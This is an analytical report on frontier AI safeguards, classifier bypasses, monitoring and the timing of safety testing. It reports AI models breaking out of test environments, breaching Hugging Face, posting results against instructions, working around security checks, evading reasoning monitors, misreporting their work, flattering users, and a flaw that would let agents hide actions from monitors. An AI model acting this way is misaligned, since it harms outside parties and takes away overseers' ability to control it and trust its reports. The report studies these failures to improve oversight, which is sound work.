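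Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such attacks. It argued that if the government applied this standard to the whole industry, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

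If that is right, the bypass defeated a safeguard but added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. However, Anthropic was testing the outputs that Amazon happened to obtain, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more with the same method. The Center for AI Safety also pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version would carry foreseeable risks of the same kind, large enough that they would justify intervention if the technology were not AI.

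The dispute therefore depends on how far the bypass reached, and outsiders have no independent evidence about that. Shortly before Fable 5 came out, administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced its restricted preview of GPT-5.6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, noted that the letter mentioned no change for Fable 5 and that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had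 fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but a clearance for a short list of known defenders doesn't depend on a classifier, so the bypass had done little to weaken it.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also offered officials early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

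The new classifier fixed the known fault, but the published evidence for everything else is limited, because the 99% figure applies to one technique and the public knows CAISI's verdict only from the company CAISI was judging. The government also didn't state what block rate would have been enough, so another developer can't tell from this case what it would have to show.

To replace such improvisation, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. A clearance could be set to lapse when a bypass reaches a certain score. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on added ability and breadth. But developers have an interest in giving low scores to bypasses of their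 own safeguards, so someone else should check the scores.

### What a 99% block rate means

A block rate of 99% sounds close to complete protection, but an attacker can try more than once. If safeguards block each attempt with probability b, and attempts are independent, then

> chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − bⁿ

With b = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
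|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any attempt getting through below 5% over 100 attempts, a developer needs to block about 99.95% of attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence requires blocking roughly 5,800 consecutive test attempts.

Small improvements near the top of the scale therefore matter a great deal. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page that an agent reads, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%. OpenAI applies the same logic to its tests with persistent attackers, where the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

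Real attempts are rarely independent. If 99 of 100 techniques never work and one always does, the average block rate is 99%. An attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries each technique once is certain to succeed. Once someone publishes the working technique, everyone can succeed on the first attempt. The average is the same in all three cases, so a developer has to report how its misses are distributed as well as how many there are.

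Attackers also learn from refusals, and software can automate this. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. A universal bypass works across a whole class of harmful requests.

Dependence between attempts also matters for long attacks. If a project needs three harmful answers and the attacker gets one try at each, a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts would let all three through one time in a million, provided its decisions were independent. But an attacker with a universal bypass can get the second and third answers as easily as the first. Anthropic had found no universal bypass of Fable 5 by the end of June, which is more reassuring than its 99% figure.

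### What monitoring and account bans add

A ban limits the number of attempts, n. Under Orrin's rule of suspension after three blocked requests, an attacker facing a 99% block rate has about a 3% chance of success per account. To bring the overall chance back to 63%, the attacker needs about 33 accounts. If a convincing false identity costs $300 (an invented figure), those accounts cost about $10,000, and the attacker must also avoid leaving a pattern that connects them. The ban doesn't stop requests that look harmless enough to pass, because they don't count toward suspension.

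Monitoring can catch what the classifier missed, and it is more useful when the harm takes longer. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, so an alert within the first hour would leave time to stop it. But if the model gives a single dangerous answer about a pathogen, the user has the information before anyone reads the alert, and a ban only prevents further questions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two such layers for Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it uses tools to monitor all of the model's outside work for signs of misaligned behaviour. It also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers tell it to. OpenAI saw this mainly in tests that pushed the model to hide, so the finding is a reason to check the monitors regularly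 but doesn't show that they have failed.

Layered safeguards multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. A classifier that misses one attack in 100 and a monitor that misses one in 10 would together miss one in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated. If the monitor misses every attack that the classifier misses, the combined rate stays at one in 100.

### Access for vetted users

Security staff need many of the abilities that attackers want, so a classifier strict enough for the public hinders their work. Vetted access gives them a version with fewer safeguards. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in June 2026. OpenAI similarly limits who can use Astra's strongest cyber tools, and Anthropic has set up a biology access programme with the US government.

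For these users the clearance rests on field U, which has its own version of the block-rate problem. Suppose each of 200 firms has a 0.1% chance per year of a rogue employee or stolen login putting the model in the wrong hands. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Adding firms to the list helps more defenders but raises that chance. Monitoring still helps, because a security firm's normal work has a recognisable pattern that a thief may not follow.

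Vetting users also means deciding whose purposes are acceptable. According to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. Whoever writes a clearance for "trusted" users should therefore specify what those users may do with the model as well as who they are.

### When developers loosen safeguards

Safeguards that block too many harmless requests create pressure to relax them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, though the term can also mean the gap between a test score and a threshold. The margin works because a bypass that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches harmless material. Narrowing the margin moves the boundary closer to the dangerous requests.

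On 7 August Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the number of biology requests that the model passed to a weaker one fell by about 85% in the company's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules that define permitted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

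This was far more careful than the change made by the invented engineer at Orrin Labs, who raised a cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6. Raising a cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic published the 85% fall in false alarms but not the share of harmful requests that the new classifier stopped, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better discrimination. "Generally" could mean that it stopped 99.9% of harmful requests or 95%. At 95%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

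The announcement also does not mention any government test of the looser classifier. In June Anthropic had promised to share safeguards it built in response to significant bypasses, so that officials could test them, and to give early access to the safeguards on models that materially advance the frontier. Neither promise clearly covers a loosened safeguard on a model already in use, although a new test is most useful in that case.

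The fallback model, which answers blocked requests, also changed, though less visibly. In June it was Opus 4.8, and by August it was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology than Fable 5 and less useful to a malicious user. But a block that passes the request to another model protects only as far as that model is safe, so a clearance for Fable 5 has to name the fallback model and lapse when Anthropic replaces it.

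In September Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 and reported 60% fewer false alarms. It attributed part of the drop to letting users find vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, which led to an order that took two models offline. Allowing everyone to do this may be sensible, since defenders benefit and weaker models could already do some of it. But that part of the drop comes from a change in what Anthropic allows, not from a more accurate classifier. A developer should report the two effects separately, because a change in what it allows alters the risk even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

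### Measuring how much safeguards can bear

The disagreement over Fable 5 would be easier to settle if someone measured how much safeguards hinder attackers. An outside team could give skilled attackers fixed budgets to attempt a set of harmful tasks in isolated copies of real systems. The attackers would start with the unprotected model, and the team would then add classifiers, monitoring, and finally bans and identity checks. For each stage, the team would publish the share of tasks completed, the time and money spent before the first success, and whether the same bypass worked on other tasks.

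Zero Energy provides a baseline, since it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 without safeguards. If skilled attackers could do the same through the public product for $500, a clearance could hardly rely on its safeguards. If it took them $2 million and monitoring caught most of them before they succeeded, the safeguards could support a clearance that covers attacks by ordinary criminals, though perhaps not by a state. The team would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed a classifier or a fallback model, and again some months after release, when outsiders had had time to share what they had learned.

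Such tests would also show how long a set of safeguards lasts before its first serious bypass. For hacking, AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Once an open model catches up, an attacker can use it without a classifier. If a closed model's safeguards hold for seven months, they would therefore have provided most of the protection they can against misuse, provided that defenders used the time to repair the flaws the model can find. If safeguards typically fail within weeks, developers should limit models of this kind to vetted users until those repairs are further along.

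## Whether release is the right moment to test

A release clearance governs what happens once outsiders can use a model. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, and it may already have acted on computers outside the company. The developer will also keep changing the model after release. Critics therefore argue that testing at release cannot prevent harms that occur earlier or detect those that later changes introduce, and that review should run from the start of training until the developer withdraws the model.

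Safety engineers in other fields already follow a process that starts with development and ends only when the system goes out of service, as Long (2026) describes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

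This is a smaller problem for Barnett and Thiergart than for the other two camps, because they aimed their rule at development from the start. Developers' frameworks cover the earlier stages unevenly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" model, but it first applied that label in September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into another company. Its governance framework of May 2026 covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The American executive order has the largest gap, because it counts the government's 30 days of access back from a planned release.

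### The last point of control

Defenders of release-time testing reply that release is the last point at which a developer can withhold a model from people it doesn't know. A rough formula shows why this matters:

> exposure ≈ people using the model each day × (days to notice a fault + days to withdraw the model)

A test before release finds a fault while the number of users is still small. Suppose 200 employees use a faulty model, and the company takes ten days to notice the fault and one to withdraw the model. The exposure is 2,200 person-days. If 100 million people use the model daily after release, the exposure is 400 million person-days, even if the company needs only three days to notice the fault and one to withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer can never complete the withdrawal, so the exposure has no upper limit.

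Tests run before release are also useful after it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes how pre-deployment evaluations inform release conditions and safeguard design, then help refine both later.

The formula works for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice or help with a crime, but not for an agent that attacks an outside company during a test, because the agent can do that before it has any users.

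### Which o1 OpenAI tested

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published the same day, labels its dangerous-capability results "o1" but notes that they came from a "near-final" model and that the production version might score differently. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint.

Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several tests. With 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle, o1 solved 13% of the university-level puzzles, compared with 25% for o1-preview, and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 16%. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that some results came from an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. Roon added that the tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, rather than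 to measure capability strictly. This is a poor defence, because a test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the tested version is at least as capable as the released one.

The blogger thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that testing a weaker version defeated the card's purpose. On 19 December, OpenAI added a section naming the checkpoints (OpenAI, 2024).

| Version | What OpenAI's card covers |
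|---|---|
| o1-near-final-checkpoint | Dangerous-capability tests and attacks by outside testers |
| o1-dec5-release | Refusals, resistance to bypasses, other safety tests, written reasoning and multilingual tests |
| Improved o1, launched 17 December | Nothing |

Both tested checkpoints shared a base model. The released one had further training that improved how it followed instructions and formats, and OpenAI determined that the earlier dangerous-capability results still applied.

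That judgement was probably right, but OpenAI had a specific reason to check it. In the original card, it had attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It then improved o1's instruction-following between the test and the release, so the released o1 would probably have solved more puzzles. The rating might well have stayed the same, since OpenAI had also rated o1-preview "Low" for cybersecurity despite its higher scores. Running the hundred or so puzzles again would have shown whether the judgement was right.

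Readers could also learn little from the original card about which version of o1 each test had used. thezvi had concluded that only the outside testers' reports described the real o1. The revised card shows almost the reverse. The outside testers had the near-final version, while several of OpenAI's own safety tests used the released one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records a joint test by the American and British government institutes, but OpenAI's card gives none of their results and refers only to "a version of the o1 model".

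OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* is clearer about which checkpoint each test used. It names both checkpoints and states that the outside attack testing and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final one, and that all other tests used the launched model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a full round of tests on its GPT-4o update before release, but still had to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

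OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and a comparison in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some of the experienced staff reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the user data.

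The user data was very unlikely to reveal this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then checked it by asking whether users approved. A model that pleased people too much would pass easily. The expert testers' unease was better evidence because it came from a different kind of judgement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints. OpenAI responded quickly, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a five-day fault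 could reach many of them.

OpenAI then changed its procedures:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the user data look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the deployment process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- Announcements of small updates include their known limitations.

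These changes leave the timing of the test as it was. OpenAI tested at a reasonable time, but it measured the wrong things and then gave too little weight to the people who noticed the problem. Its frontier safety framework wouldn't have helped either, because flattery is not one of the harms it covers.

### Incidents before release in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model that only OpenAI staff could use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it got around the limits of its test environment and posted its results to a public website, although staff had told it to report them only inside the company.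 In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had stopped its first attempt.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it. Earlier controls judged single actions, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

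To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it gave no figures. At least one missed action sounds more serious than that, because the model had tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

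Even this limited internal use had effects that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The information was harmless, but a dangerous technique would have spread the same way.

In a more serious incident that same month, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation caused the harm, so more testing before release would not have prevented it and could have created more chances for it to happen.

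OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. If someone had acted on such an alert in July, they would have had ample time to stop the agents. However, OpenAI already knew about this attack when it built the new monitoring.

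A second escape, in September, was a fairer test. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reported that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

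Monitoring also has weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research piloted a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, although some of that activity may have happened after release.

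### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

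OpenAI's decision to hold back a model before the public had it is the strongest case for testing at release. The company compared the candidate with its predecessor and measured behaviour as well as ability, which was consistent with the lesson it drew from GPT-4o in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

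The test could have come earlier. OpenAI had already paid for the training, and staff had to run a deceptive model inside the company to test it. OpenAI planned to recover part of the cost by using the same base model for further training. The cancellation did not halt the series for long, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

### Which trigger would have caught each problem

The entries below are judgements about what each kind of re-test trigger would have done, except where staff actually found the problem that way.

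| Case | Version change | Elapsed time | New permissions | Incident report | Monitoring signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes, if every new checkpoint had to repeat the tests | No | No | Late: criticism led to a corrected card | No |
| GPT-4o update | No: OpenAI tested the new version, but not for sycophancy | No | No | Yes, within days | Yes, within days |
| Long-horizon model | No: the existing tests missed the problem | No | Perhaps, if longer unattended runs had required longer tests | Only after the model had acted | Yes: this is how staff found it |
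| Agents that reached Hugging Face | No | No | Perhaps, if running agents without safeguards had required a check of the test environment | Too late | Yes, judging by the replay |
| September escape | No | No | No | Only after the escape | Yes, within 15 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes: tests before release found the problem | No | No | No | Perhaps, during internal use |

Monitoring does best in this table, and re-testing at set intervals would have caught none of the cases. This is partly because the table includes only cases that became known, and the slow gains that a schedule such as Anthropic's is meant to catch don't produce a newsworthy incident on a particular day. All six cases also come from one company, though other developers have had incidents too. For example, a report from outside researchers exposed the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5.

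The table also shows that a trigger for re-testing is useful only if the tests cover the relevant problem. OpenAI re-tested GPT-4o when the version changed but learned nothing about sycophancy. The same trigger worked for GPT-6.1 Astra because the tests covered honesty and permission.

One way to reconcile the two positions is to test before every increase in access, the largest being public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, OpenAI had deployed the long-horizon model when staff began using it for practical work. In November OpenAI described a similar arrangement, in which a model needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research to internal use and another to reach the public. This arrangement relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research,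 and more on the model's own alignment as access widens.

But these reviews would not have stopped the agents that reached Hugging Face, because those agents were still in the research stage. OpenAI has proposed something closer to continuous review for that stage.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system, but OpenAI's proposal applies safety cases to systems that nobody is deploying yet.

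The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* sets out the main guidelines:

Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on training tasks, and should check training data by hand and with AI agents. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition at which the model may not proceed further. They should hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, because a model penalised for stating a bad intention may learn to leave it out.

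**Containment.** Developers should attack their own test environments with checkpoints from the current training run and close any gaps they find.

A live monitoring system should watch for misaligned actions, alert a person on call, and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

A case for continuing a training run is hard to make because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart's objections to forecasts also apply here, since nobody can say with confidence what another month of training will add. Containment partly avoids this problem. OpenAI can argue that whatever the model learns before the next review, it will have no internet connection and staff will notice if it tries to get one. Staff can test that claim with today's checkpoint. They still have to assume that the model won't become much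 better at escaping before the next test, but this is a narrower forecast than one about everything it might learn.

Long doubts that the methods of safety engineering work for advanced AI. An engineer starts by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the environment it will operate in, and usually considers intended use rather than attack. An agent that searches for a way out of its environment disrupts both steps. A boundary around the sandbox leaves out companies like Hugging Face, while a boundary around everything an escaped agent could reach makes developers answer for computers they don't control. A safety case can still be useful, but its argument about containment has to treat the model as a possible attacker.

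The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, so they would not have applied when the long-horizon model went wrong while staff were using it. In September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases as a process, but said only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at each stage. thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". That seems fair, provided someone outside the training team can reject a weak safety case.

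### What continuous review costs

Reviewing a model during training either delays the project or makes it less certain that the results apply to the current model. Suppose a fictional developer, Orrin Labs, trains Tamarin-3 for 12 weeks and reviews a checkpoint every two weeks, with each review taking one week. If training stops for all six reviews, the project takes 18 weeks. If training continues during the first five reviews and only the last one delays release, the project takes 13 weeks, but the model has trained for another week by the time each interim review ends.

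Monitoring uses computing power as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts OpenAI's extra computing during development at 20%. For a hypothetical training project that would otherwise use $500 million of computing, that would add $100 million. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one, so a rule requiring monitoring would favour the companies already at the frontier.

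False alarms may be harder to manage than the computing bill. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a week and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours a week, roughly four full-time jobs. If the monitor wrongly flags 1%, the reviews take more than 40 full-time jobs. The developer will then want to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI described its first long-session monitor as deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to interrupt less. Each adjustment can weaken the safeguard, so each needs its own test.

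Outside reviewers would need lasting access to internal systems. In their pilot, METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI had not fixed, which shows that such access is worthwhile. But they left without confirming the repairs, so a single visit is not enough. Few organisations have people who can do this work, and those people can't review other companies while they are working inside one.

Finally, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements delay its releases, and accepted this in return for greater confidence. A shared standard would keep a cautious company from being the only one delayed. thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. AISI wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

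### Measuring when problems first appear

Checkpoints that developers have already saved could settle much of the disagreement about when to test. An outside team could run the tests that exposed GPT-6.1 Astra's deception on versions from earlier in its training. If the problem was visible weeks before the final tests, earlier review would have saved money and limited the use of a bad model inside the company. If it appeared only in the last version, testing much before release would not have helped. Repeating this for several models, and for both conduct and abilities such as hacking, would show which dangers develop early enough to justify regular review.

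A separate experiment should measure how far developers can rely on monitoring. Outsiders would stage escapes and other forbidden actions in isolated copies of a company's systems, without telling the people who built the monitors what to expect. They would record the share of incidents caught, how long before the simulated harm each one was caught, and the number of false alarms.

If monitors caught nearly all of the staged incidents with hours to spare, developers of hosted models could reasonably rely less on release tests and more on limited access that they widen in steps. If the monitors missed a third, developers would need stronger isolation before running such agents, even for a test. Open-weight models would still need a release test whatever the result, because developers cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies.
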